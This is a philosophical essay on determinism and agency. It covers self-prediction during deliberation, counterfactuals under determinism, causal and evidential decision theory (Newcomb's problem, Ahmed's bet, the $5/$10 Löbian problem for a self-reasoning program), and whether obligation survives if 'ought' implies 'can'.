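In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that you can be certain you will do something and still deliberate about whether to do it. You answer the question of whether you *will* do it with evidence, and the separate question of whether *to* do it with reasons for or against doing it. Suppose a friend who knows you very well is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her completely. You might know that you will, but not have decided to, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. Chevarie-Cossette mentions a similar case, in which a chess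 novice whose teacher has told him to castle knows that he will, but wants to see why it is a good move before he decides.

According to Hieronymi, when it is unreasonable to try to decide about an outcome, the reason is usually that your decision can't affect it. A person may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and know that nothing she does will change this. She is uncertain whether she will become ill, but that isn't for her to decide. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but depends on your decision.

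This also suggests a different explanation of why Nadia ignores chocolate: she has already weighed the reasons against it. A defender of Pereboom could insist that anyone still deliberating can't be completely certain, but without independent evidence this makes the condition true by definition. If Hieronymi is right, deliberation requires only a belief that it can make a difference, not ignorance. The nurse could use the hospital's rule even if a reliable colleague had told her she would follow it.

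Predicting that you will act badly is more of a problem. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he betrays it now to impress people. This is clearly a bad excuse. But revealing the secret now might be acceptable if he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do much more damage. Hieronymi concludes that when you plan around a lapse you expect, you should still be guided by the reasons you would want to act on if you could rely on yourself. So a nurse's prediction that she will keep quiet doesn't excuse her silence, but it does give her a good reason to ask a colleague to make sure she reports.

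### Probabilities for your own acts

Some philosophers deny that a deliberator can even have a probability for what she will do. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends this claim against Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, who found no compelling case for it. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, reconstructs one of Levi's main arguments roughly as follows:

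1. Suppose that a rational agent assigns probabilities to her options while she deliberates.
2. She must then be certain that she will choose rationally, so the only options she regards as serious possibilities are those that the principles of rational choice allow.
3. An option is available to her only if she regards it as a serious possibility.
4. So the principles have no available options left to rule out.
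5. But the principles do sometimes rule out available options. In those cases, a rational agent can't assign probabilities to her options.

Hájek rejects several of these steps. A rational agent may be uncertain whether she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain, she may need time to work out which option is rational. Someone who is sure she will order red wine is still able to order white. The point about time is especially relevant to agents with limited computing power, since an agent who immediately saw which options were rational would not need to deliberate.

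Levi and Wolfgang Spohn also argued from betting. We can measure a person's probability for an event by how much she would pay for a bet on it, but this method fails for her own choices. Suppose a diner would enjoy white wine $2 more than red, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She should be willing to pay almost $8 for it, because she can then order red and still come out ahead. We can't infer from this price how likely she was to order red. But this argument shows only that betting is a bad way to measure such probabilities. A jockey's bets on her own race may be misleading for similar reasons, yet she can still have a good idea of her chances.

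Hájek also points out that Levi's view would rule out many other probabilities. Suppose Hájek is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either.

Levi and Spohn also objected that probabilities for your own options don't help you choose between them. This seems mostly right. If reporting the error is worth 80 and keeping quiet is worth 20, reporting is better by 60 whether the nurse thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to do it. But the probability may still help her make other decisions. If she will probably stay late to fill in the report, she should tell her family not to wait for dinner.

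## How can options be compared when only one of them can happen?

A rule such as "do whatever is better for the patient" requires the nurse to compare reporting the error with keeping quiet, although she will do only one of them. Suppose she will report it. Then "If I kept quiet, the patient would be worse off" describes something that never happens. The replies to the lazy argument also relied on such statements, for example that a patient with meningitis would have died if she hadn't called a doctor. We need to know what makes these statements true if the past and the laws of nature allow only one act.

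### A different past or different laws

Dorr (2016) starts *Against Counterfactual Miracles* with a puzzle. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together determine how many times you blink. So if you had blinked once more than you did while reading the previous sentence, either the distant past or the laws would have been different. Yet it is natural to think that both would have been the same.

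David Lewis gave up the assumption that our laws of nature would still hold if someone acted differently. On his account, "if the nurse kept quiet, the patient would be harmed" is true if the patient is harmed in the possible worlds most like ours in which she keeps quiet. As Kment summarises in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, those worlds match ours until the act or shortly before it. Then a small "miracle" occurs, meaning an event that our laws rule out, such as a few neurons firing differently. After that, everything follows our laws again. In practice, we start with the ward as it actually is, change the nurse's decision, and work out what would follow.

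Dorr prefers to keep the laws fixed and vary the past. On this view, if you had blinked once more, history would have been different all the way back. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* argues that in typical cases the difference would have been very slight until shortly before the blink. Chaos makes this easier to believe, since a tiny difference long ago can grow into a different decision today.

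In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) proposes an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if someone had acted differently.

Ismael points out in *Rethinking Time and Determinism* that, given relativity, the laws and the events that can have influenced the nurse so far don't fix what she will do a second from now, because something from further away could still reach her. We could therefore suppose that she acts differently while keeping the laws and everything in her own past the same, if something different was on its way to her. But the world would still have to be different somewhere, since the laws and the events that can reach her by the time she acts do fix what she does.

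These accounts differ about neurons and the early universe, but on each of them, no doctor would examine the patient that evening if the nurse kept quiet. That is enough to compare her options. It doesn't answer Fischer, who wanted a path to each option from the actual past under the actual laws, because a claim about what her silence would lead to can be true whether or not she is able to keep quiet.

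### Changing one variable

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed a way to compare options without describing whole worlds. We represent a situation by a few variables, with an equation for how each depends on its direct causes. To find out what would happen if the nurse reported the error, we replace the equation for her report with "yes", leave the other equations alone, and calculate the results. They call this replacement an intervention.

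Intervening on a variable can give very different results from observing it. Suppose half the dosing errors on a ward are serious, and nurses report 80% of the serious ones but only 20% of the minor ones. The first two rows of this table show how often each kind of error harms the patient, and the other two combine those rates in different ways.

| Errors | Harm if the nurse reports | Harm if she keeps quiet |
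|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20% | 50% |
| Minor | 2% | 5% |
| All, as observed | 16.4% | 14% |
| All, after an intervention | 11% | 27.5% |

In the ward's records, patients come to harm more often when nurses report an error than when they don't, because 80% of the reported errors are serious. Patients are harmed in 20% of reported serious errors and 2% of reported minor ones, so the overall rate of harm for reported errors is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. If we intervene to make nurses report every error, only half the reported errors are serious, so the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. The intervention stops the seriousness of an error from affecting whether nurses report it, but preserves the effect of reporting on harm.

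*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), a paper on investigating the decisions of automated systems, gives a practical reason for working this way: a useful counterfactual shouldn't require us to replay the world's history with large changes. The nurse's model has no variable for the early universe, so nobody has to say how it would have been different. If we added a variable for the complete past, the intervention would cut its link to her act as well, which would in effect be one of Lewis's small miracles.

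### Betting on the past

Two theories of rational choice disagree about how to rank possible acts. Evidential decision theory ranks each act by how good you would expect the outcome to be if you learned that you had done it. Causal decision theory ranks each act by how good an outcome you would expect it to cause.

The standard example of their disagreement is Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains the $1,000,000, so the expected value of taking it alone is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. But your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whether it is full or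 empty. Many philosophers find this convincing and accept causal decision theory.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that determinism leads this theory into trouble. Suzie must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. She believes that she is free to take either bet and that the past determines which she takes. The payoffs are in dollars:

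| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

P is about the past, which Suzie can't affect. A causal decision theorist who follows Lewis therefore gives P the same probability, *p*, whichever bet she is considering:

- Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1.
- Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10.

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is. If *p* is 0.5, it is worth $4.50 and Bet 2 is worth −$4.50.

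But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past caused her to do so, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Nobody can win or lose the $10. Evidential decision theory values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at +1, so it recommends Bet 2.

A committed defender of causal decision theory could say that Suzie was right to take Bet 1, because P was false and she would have lost $10 on Bet 2. People who take both boxes make the same argument when they end up with only $1,000. The argument is less convincing here, because Suzie knew beforehand that she could lose $10 on Bet 2 only if something broke the laws of nature.

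Adopting Dorr's view would solve the problem for the original bet, but Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings it back. On Dorr's view, the past would have been different had Suzie chosen differently, and so would the truth of P. A theory based on counterfactuals then recommends Bet 2, as the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out. Now let S be the state of the world yesterday, exactly as it actually was, and let Suzie bet on whether S and the laws together lead to Bet 2. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whatever she chose, and so would what follows from S under those laws. The theory again gives the proposition the same probability whichever bet she takes, and recommends the bet that is sure to lose.

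### Replies to Ahmed

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep causal decision theory but tell agents to ignore any outcome they know would violate the laws. Suzie should therefore ignore the $10 win and the $10 loss. That leaves a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 win for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In ordinary decisions, a determinist knows that some of the outcomes she is considering would violate the laws, but she doesn't know which, so she ignores none of them. For this reason, Sandgren and Williamson expect their theory to agree with causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Solomon doubts that it always does, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

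They leave open what Suzie should do if she is only 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws. If she can ignore the outcome only when she is certain it would break them, she should take Bet 1 after all. If high confidence is enough, we need to say how high. This gap matters because hardly anyone is certain of determinism.

Kment raises a different problem. Suppose a coin with a 40% chance of landing heads was tossed yesterday. Bet 1 pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, so she wins if it landed tails, a 60% chance. But she could win or lose either bet without breaking any laws, so Kment argues that Sandgren and Williamson's theory ignores none of these outcomes. It values Bet 1 at 0.4 + 0.6*p* and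 Bet 2 at 0.6*p*, and so recommends Bet 1, the worse bet.

Kment proposes holding fixed everything you know your decision doesn't affect, and evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Suzie can't affect the past or the laws, and she knows they allow Bet 1 only if P is false. So she should evaluate Bet 1 as if P were false, and Bet 2 as if P were true. This method gives the right answer with and without the coin.

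It also implies, surprisingly, that someone should follow evidential decision theory if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and causal decision theory if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, she should average the two. A convinced determinist should therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Kment admits that this leads to a jump in the values of the options. Suppose you think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, and that the past makes one of your choices 99.99% likely without settling it. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that the past settles your choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible. That explains the jump, but it is still hard to believe that the values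 could change so much because of a difference in physics that no experiment on you could detect.

James Joyce, reviewing Ahmed's book in The Journal of Philosophy (2016), argued that Suzie doesn't face a real decision. If each state of the world that she considers allows only one act, she is finding out what she will do rather than choosing. Joyce's argument, which Sandgren and Williamson quote, doesn't imply that determinists never make decisions. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider just "rain" and "no rain", and both allow either act. Suzie can't leave what determined her choice out of the states she considers, because her winnings depend on it.

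The trouble with this reply is that Suzie seems to meet the conditions for deliberation. She doesn't know which bet she will take, and she would take whichever she judged best. It is hard to see why having money at stake on the past should turn her choice into a mere discovery. Kment also describes a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet for determinism | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
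| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | +$1 |

If there is no decision to make under determinism, the agent should consider only the right-hand column, where determinism is false, and bet against determinism. But this would be a terrible bet if she is almost sure that determinism is true.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the nurse is certain that she will report the error. To evaluate keeping quiet, an evidential decision theorist needs the probability of harm given that she keeps quiet. This is the probability that she keeps quiet and harm follows, divided by the probability that she keeps quiet. Both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Hieronymi may be right that the nurse can still deliberate, but the nurse can't use conditional probabilities to compare her options.

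Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a worse problem for a computer program that reasons about its own code. The program can take $5 or $10. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

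To see why, let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program eventually finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the program gets $5. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
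3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this, since it knows its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. So S is provable, and the program takes the $5.

The proof contains no mistake. S is true, but only because the program never takes the $10, so S is useless for deciding whether to take it. That decision should depend on what the program *would* get if it took the $10, which we can find by intervening. If we set its choice to $10 and run the rest of the code, it gets $10.

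Demski and Garrabrant worry that this solution assumes somebody has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. We can do that easily because we see the program from outside, but the program is part of the world it is reasoning about. Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that almost always turns left may believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and so expect turning right to end in disaster. If that is its only reason for turning left, it has made a similar mistake.

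People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still knows that $5 is less. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that we don't yet understand.

One way round the problem is to learn from experience. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent who faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and predicts its reward. She keeps testing the hypotheses that predict more than she expects, and rejects those whose predictions prove too high. The theory never defines what she would have received for the acts she didn't choose. If Suzie faced the same two bets every day, she could learn that Bet 1 always loses a dollar and Bet 2 always wins one. But this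 method doesn't help with a decision she will make only once.

### Which norms do these puzzles affect?

These problems don't affect most everyday norms. "Call a doctor if you have a stiff neck and a fever" is a good rule because of what doctors do after people call them. Nobody has bet on the microscopic causes of the call, so the comparison comes out the same whether we imagine a small miracle or a slightly different past. Causal and evidential decision theory usually agree in such cases too. The ward's records seemed to count against reporting, but a nurse who knows how serious her own error is can look at the row for errors of that severity, and reporting is better in both rows.

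Suppose you care only about telling the truth and are confident that a certain deterministic theory is true. If somebody asks you whether it is, you should obviously say yes. But on Lewis's account, if the theory is true and you say yes, then saying no would have required a small miracle. The theory would then have been false, and "no" would have been true. A causal decision theorist who reasons this way sees no advantage in saying yes. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* notes that many existing decision theories can't require both the honest answer here and taking both boxes in problems like Newcomb's. Sandgren and Williamson suggest two repairs in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, one of which allows impossible worlds where the past and the laws stay the same but you answer differently. The puzzle arises only for statements about the laws themselves, so it doesn't affect honesty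 about ordinary matters, such as a nurse reporting a dose.

Norms of trustworthiness are more vulnerable, because other people try to predict whether we will follow them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and won't hire anyone who would steal. Once the guard has the job, stealing can't change the interviewer's earlier decision, so a causal decision theorist may see no reason not to steal if nobody would find out. But a person who reasons this way is unlikely to get the job. This problem arises whenever the interviewer is a good enough judge of character, whether or not determinism is true.

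## Does "ought" apply if nobody could have done otherwise?

If the nurse keeps quiet about the wrong dose, her patient is worse off than if she had reported it. But if "ought" implies "can", the claim that she ought to have reported it is true only if she was able to.

### Haji's argument

The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji has argued since the 1990s that determinism threatens obligation directly, and not just blame. Elzein, in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, gives a simplified version of the argument, which begins like this:

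1. If determinism is true, nobody is ever able to do anything except what she does.
2. An agent is obliged to do something only if she is able to do it.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is ever obliged to do anything except what she does.

Philosophers usually support the first premise with van Inwagen's consequence argument: we have no control over the distant past or the laws of nature, so we have no control over what follows from them.

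This already implies that nobody has ever broken a moral duty. But it allows people to have duties that they fulfil. To show that there are no obligations at all, Haji needs a second principle, that "ought" implies "able not to":

4. An agent is obliged to do something only if she is able not to do it.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is ever obliged to do what she does.

The table shows what happens to the claim that the nurse ought to report the error.

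| What the past determines | If "ought" implies only "can" | If "ought" also implies "able not to" |
|---|---|---|
| She reports it | The claim may be true | The claim is false |
| She keeps quiet | The claim is false | The claim is false |

In *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (2021), Haji tries to reach the stronger conclusion from a less controversial premise, that an act is impermissible if and only if you are obliged not to do it. Together with "ought" implies "can", this entails that an act is impermissible only if you can avoid it. Haji infers that if nobody can avoid what they do, nothing is impermissible. Nothing would be obligatory either, because failing to do something obligatory would be impermissible.

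The first of these inferences is too strong. If people cannot avoid doing what they do, it follows only that none of their actual actions is impermissible. A nurse who reports the error avoids keeping quiet, so she is able to avoid it, and keeping quiet may still be impermissible for her. She therefore still has her duty to report, and Haji still needs the "able not to" principle.

The stronger conclusion, if true, would affect even people who have already given up on blame. Pereboom, for example, thinks we may detain dangerous criminals for the same reason we quarantine people with infectious diseases, even if neither group is to blame. Haji points out that Pereboom is still claiming that detention is permissible. On Haji's view, nothing in a deterministic world is permissible unless people can do otherwise in some sense that determinism allows.

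### Duties that you can't help fulfilling

Haji counts psychological inability as real inability. This seems right in some cases, because we wouldn't usually expect someone to save a drowning child if a severe phobia kept her out of the water. But it makes it hard to accept that "ought" implies "able not to". Elzein could not cut off a healthy child's arms with a chainsaw, even for money. On this principle, Elzein and anyone else psychologically incapable of doing so would have no duty to refrain from it.

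Elzein agrees that people who are incapable of an act that horrifies them deserve no praise for not doing it, but says that whether they have a duty not to do it is a separate question. Their horror at the act may even come from seeing that it is wrong.

Haji's main defence appeals to symmetry. Haji argues that it is difficult to see why obligation and wrongness should require different kinds of control. Elzein replies that "ought" implies "can" is appealing because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, not because obligation requires two options. Demanding the inevitable may be pointless, but it isn't unreasonable in the same way, since no demand is easier to meet. Reasons in general seem to work like this. Being unable to eat undermines a starving person's reason to eat, but being unable to resist eating does not.

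Haji has another defence, based on the philosopher Fred Feldman's theory that we ought to bring about the best of the possible worlds open to us. The sun rises tomorrow in all of those worlds, so the theory seems to imply that we have a duty to make the sun rise. Haji avoids this result by adding that we are obliged to bring something about only if we could also have prevented it. Elzein suggests instead that our duties concern only outcomes that depend on our intentions. The sunrise doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but the child's safety does, even if nobody present could form the intention to hurt her. Elzein's solution is better because it rules out a duty to make the sun rise without implying that decent people have no duty to spare the child.

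Intuitions about the principle vary. In his review of Haji's book *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Pereboom thinks you ought to feed your child even if you couldn't bring yourself not to. But when he asked a class of 70 undergraduates, most of them agreed with Haji that "ought" doesn't apply in that case. Some of them may have been thinking instead about whether such a parent deserves credit.

### Ada and her uncle

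Without the "able not to" principle, only the weaker conclusion follows, that nobody is ever obliged to do anything except what she does. Elzein accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what difference it would make to someone who believed it.

Ada is alone with her rich uncle when he collapses, apparently from a heart attack. His will leaves everything to her, but he was going to change it later that day in favour of his two small children, whose mother has just died and who would otherwise be destitute. Nobody knows Ada is there. If she walks away without calling an ambulance, she can buy a Ferrari. She believes that she is obliged to call only if she will call.

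Elzein argues that Ada can deliberate just as she would have before she acquired this belief. To work out what to do, she needs to compare the two outcomes, and the one in which she calls is better on almost any moral theory. She doesn't first need to know whether she has a duty, because duties depend on what is valuable about the options. Elzein thinks this is true even for Kant, whose duties express respect for other rational beings. (Someone who thinks that acts are right only because God commands them might disagree.)

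Determinism might have made Ada unable to call, but it might equally have made her unable to walk away, and she can't tell which until she decides. Doubting that you can do something is rarely a good reason not to try. Elzein imagines Sofia, the only person who can reach the button that starts a hospital's back-up generator during a power cut. Hundreds of patients depend on the generator. It would be absurd for Sofia to reason that she ought to start the generator only if she can, that the button might be broken, and that she therefore needn't press it.

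A more troubling consequence is that Ada seems able to escape her duty to call just by not calling. If she walks away, this shows that she was unable to call, and so had no duty to.

Elzein answers that we can escape many ordinary duties too. You can avoid having to keep a promise by not making one, or having to feed your children by not having any. But someone who has made a promise can still break it, whereas Ada can't break a duty that exists only if she fulfils it. The examples show that a duty can depend on an earlier choice, but they don't make it less odd that no duty could ever be broken.

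Elzein has a better explanation of why Ada would take on the duty. Aisha believes that she ought to give blood whenever she is eligible. She is choosing between a holiday in Europe and one in sub-Saharan Africa, which would make her ineligible for at least a year. If she cares about the people who need blood, she won't choose Africa to escape the duty, because they will need blood just as much whether or not she is obliged to give it. Similarly, Ada's reason to fulfil the duty is that her uncle will otherwise die, which is just as good a reason to take it on. If she didn't care about him, she might break the duty even after taking it on.

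This answer is convincing about Ada's motives, but it is hard to reconcile with what Elzein says about hunger. If being unable to eat undermines a starving person's reason to eat, then being unable to call undermines Ada's reason to call. So if she walks away, she had no duty to call and perhaps no reason to either. Haji accepts this result about reasons, and Fischer's demand for a path from the actual past leads to a similar one. Elzein can still say that Ada doesn't know any of this while she is deciding, and that her uncle's life is worth more than a Ferrari. This is enough to guide her, but it doesn't make it true, after she has walked away, that she ought to have called. Elzein admits that the result seems paradoxical, and suspects that the sense of "can" in "ought" implies "can" may not be the one that determinism rules out.

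### What "can" might mean

Haji distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "can". In the strong sense, the nurse who kept quiet could have reported the error only if there is a possible world with the same past and laws in which she reports it. Determinism rules out such a world. In the weak sense, associated with G. E. Moore, "she could have reported it" means that she would have reported it if she had chosen to, which can be true under determinism. A compatibilist can therefore accept that "ought" implies "can", read "can" weakly, and conclude that the nurse could have reported the error and ought to have. *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* calls this the most promising compatibilist reply.

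Moore's version is too simple. Someone with a severe phobia of water might swim well if she chose to, but be unable to make that choice. By Moore's test, she is still able to save a drowning child. A compatibilist who wants to excuse her has to add a condition, perhaps that her choices respond to reasons.

In a later book, Haji objects that the weak sense is also too vague. If you know how to ride a bicycle, you have a *general* ability to ride even when you are asleep with no bicycle in the house, and a *specific* ability when you are awake and have a bicycle and time to ride it. The difference between general and specific abilities is one of degree, and Haji sees no principled way for a defender of the weak sense to say how specific an ability someone needs in order to have an obligation.

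In *Obligation and Responsibility*, a review of that book, Pereboom (2024) replies that we can consult particular cases. If you promised to collect a friend from the airport but your car has broken down on the way, you aren't obliged to arrive, even though you have the general ability to drive. So obligation requires a fairly specific ability, and everyone can agree on that before asking whether the ability is weak or strong. Pereboom then describes Mario, who speaks Italian and English and orders in English at an Italian restaurant in New York. The menu is in both languages and the waiter speaks Italian. "You could have ordered in Italian" seems true, and it is about a specific ability, but determinism makes it false if we hold the past and the laws fixed.

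An incompatibilist could say that the sentence seems true only because we don't usually assume determinism when we talk about restaurants. But Elzein's explanation of why "ought" implies "can" also favours the weak sense. It would be unreasonable to demand that Ada call an ambulance if her phone were broken, because she would fail however hard she tried. If the phone works and she would call if she decided to, the demand isn't unreasonable for that reason, even if the past determines that she won't decide to.

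### Giving up the principle

Another way to save the nurse's obligation is to deny that "ought" implies "can". Fischer does this using a kind of example invented by Harry Frankfurt. Jones steals some pears. Unknown to him, Black is watching and would force him to steal them if he showed any sign of holding back, but Black never has to intervene. Jones seems to be to blame for stealing the pears, although he couldn't have avoided it. Fischer concludes that Jones also ought not to have stolen them.

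Haji and Pereboom resist the last step. Pereboom, following Nelkin, says that telling Jones he ought not to steal directs him towards not stealing, which makes sense only if he can refrain. Blaming him for what he did doesn't direct him towards anything. So the example may show that blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, without showing the same about "ought".

Researchers have also asked whether ordinary people accept the principle. *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* (Morris 2023) describes two sets of experiments in which participants said people were obliged to do things they were unable to do. Kurthy and colleagues thought the questions were ambiguous. When they repeated one set with clearer questions, the results reversed, at least where people hadn't caused their own inability. The evidence therefore slightly supports the principle, but it doesn't show whether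 participants meant "can" in the strong sense.

*More Work for Hard Incompatibilism* (Sommers, 2009) examines another, more general argument that Pereboom has used against Haji. Haji's principles imply that if determinism is true, nothing Hitler did was wrong. Pereboom argues that this is so hard to believe that it counts against the principles, however plausible they look by themselves. Sommers points out that the same argument threatens Pereboom's own view that nobody, including Hitler, deserves blame for anything. In both cases, we have to decide whether we are more confident of the principles or of the judgements they contradict.

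### Replacing obligation

A hard determinist can't easily adopt the weak sense of "can". Vilhauer (2008), in *Hard Determinism, Humeanism, and Virtue Ethics*, explains that if being able to act otherwise in the weak sense is enough for obligation, it is hard to say why it isn't also enough for moral responsibility. The hard determinist would then be moving toward compatibilism. Some philosophers who doubt free will have therefore looked for a substitute for obligation.

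Pereboom proposes an "ought" of recommendation. In this sense, telling someone that she ought to give to Oxfam recommends giving as a good thing to do. This requires only that, for all the speaker knows, she might give. The recommendation can still have been sensible if she turns out to have been causally determined not to. Pereboom stresses that this "ought" does not express an obligation.

Vilhauer does without "ought" altogether. Doug is tempted to steal a car, but he wants to act virtuously and believes that stealing isn't virtuous. This desire and belief give him a reason not to steal, and he still has that reason if kleptomania makes him steal the car, because he still has the desire and belief. The disadvantage is that someone with no desire to be virtuous has no such reason. If all Ada wants is the Ferrari, Vilhauer can call her vicious, but can't say that she has a moral reason to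 call an ambulance.

In *Culpability Without Ability*, Ma tries to keep more of our ordinary talk. Ma is replying to van Inwagen's 2025 argument that it is correct to advise someone to do something only if she is able to do it. In van Inwagen's example, it would be no use telling a friend to take his date to a restaurant in Paris that he can't afford and couldn't reach in time. Ma answers that advice is meant to influence what people do, so it is enough that the person would have succeeded if he had received the advice and then tried to follow it. The advice about Paris fails this test, but "feed the cat" usually passes.

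This is a good account of when advice is useful. But what someone would do if he tried is very close to what he can do in Moore's sense. So the account relies on the kind of ability that compatibilists defend, even though Ma presents it as a way for hard determinists to do without the ability to act otherwise.

Morris raises a similar problem for Pereboom. An "ought" may be useful, and the speaker may not know it will go unheeded, but that doesn't make it true. Morris also sees no reason to deny that determined people are responsible and have free will if this looser kind of "ought" is enough for real obligations. Pereboom can answer the second point, because we can recommend an act to someone without implying that she would deserve to suffer for not doing it. But the first point is correct, and Pereboom accepts it. Learning that it would have been sensible to recommend reporting the error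 doesn't tell us whether the nurse was *obliged* to report it.

Morris also accuses Pereboom of a double standard. Pereboom objects when compatibilists redefine "free will" so that it no longer involves deserving blame, because most people would misunderstand them. But most people also connect wrongdoing with blame, and Pereboom uses "wrong" without that connection. A hard determinist can avoid this charge by saying openly, as Vilhauer does, that some of our ordinary moral judgements are false and that other judgements can serve some of the same purposes.

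### Does anything follow from hard determinism?

Nys and van Donselaar (2025), in *Punishing the Innocent?*, argue that hard determinism is "normatively impotent", meaning it has no consequences for what anyone ought to do. They argue mainly against Galen Strawson, who thinks nobody is ultimately responsible for anything and concludes that it is never just to punish people because they deserve it. Saul Smilansky further concluded that if all criminals are innocent, we have to compensate those we lock up. Prisons would become five-star resorts, an arrangement Smilansky calls "funishment", and would no longer deter anyone.

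Nys and van Donselaar think both arguments wrongly assume that if nobody can be guilty, everyone is innocent. A rock isn't alive, but it isn't dead either. They think hard determinists should say that guilt and innocence don't apply to people at all, in which case nobody deserves compensation either.

Nys and van Donselaar then argue that hard determinists can't tell anyone to do anything. Suppose a student who badly wants to pass an exam gets drunk the night before. If he couldn't have stayed sober, then it's false that he ought to have, even for his own sake. The same goes for beliefs. If a reader rejects Strawson's argument, she couldn't have accepted it, so it's false that she ought to have. They wonder why anyone would then write the argument down.

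Nys and van Donselaar are right that no "ought" follows from hard determinism alone, but the same is true of most descriptions of the world. They also make the stronger claim that a hard determinist contradicts herself whenever she says that somebody ought to do something. This claim has the same gap as Haji's 2021 argument. The principle that "ought" implies "can" makes such a statement false if the person doesn't do the thing, but not if they do. A hard determinist can therefore consistently say that a student who stayed sober did what he ought to have done. To rule this out, Nys and van Donselaar would need the "able not to" principle, which they don't defend.

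Arguments are also worth writing down because they can show that their conclusions are true, whether or not anyone is obliged to believe them, and some readers will believe a conclusion because they see that the premises support it. Nys and van Donselaar consider the reply that arguments influence readers, but say that this turns arguments into a kind of manipulative "massage". That would be fair if arguments persuaded people regardless of whether they were any good. But a reader who would have rejected an argument if she had found a mistake in it is responding to its merits, even if the past determined her response.

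Elzein and Pernu discuss a related worry about arguing against free will. If having good reasons to assert something requires freedom, then sceptics presuppose free will when they assert that it doesn't exist. But whether good reasons require the ability to do otherwise is the question that the "able not to" principle raises. A proof is hardly a worse reason to believe its conclusion because it leaves you unable to doubt it.

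### What not knowing contributes

Vilhauer considers a version of Doug who knows that determinism is true but can't predict whether he will steal the car, because the world is too complicated. Doug can consistently believe that he ought not to steal it. He doesn't know that he will, so he doesn't know that he is unable to refrain. He "can" refrain in the sense that, as far as he knows, nothing rules it out. Deliberation seems to require this epistemic openness.

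But this sense of "can" doesn't by itself satisfy a principle that demands real ability. Suppose Ada's phone is broken and she doesn't know it. As far as she knows, she can call an ambulance, and it is sensible for her to try, but she can't call one. Similarly, if a hard determinist is right that Doug lacks the ability to refrain, not knowing this doesn't give him the ability. On that view, when he drives away in the car, he learns that he was unable to refrain, and so that it was never true that he ought to.

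Even before Doug acts, not knowing what he will do doesn't fully protect his confidence that he ought to refrain. If he is certain of hard determinism, he thinks that he can refrain only if he will, and that he ought to refrain only if he can. So he can't consistently be more confident that he ought to refrain than that he will. If he thinks he is only 30% likely to refrain, he can be at most 30% confident that he has a duty to. People who expect to behave badly would have the least reason to believe in their duties. Vilhauer adds that people who are less sure of a duty will probably be less motivated to fulfil it. Neither Doug's desire to be virtuous nor Ada's comparison of a Ferrari with her uncle's life has this problem.

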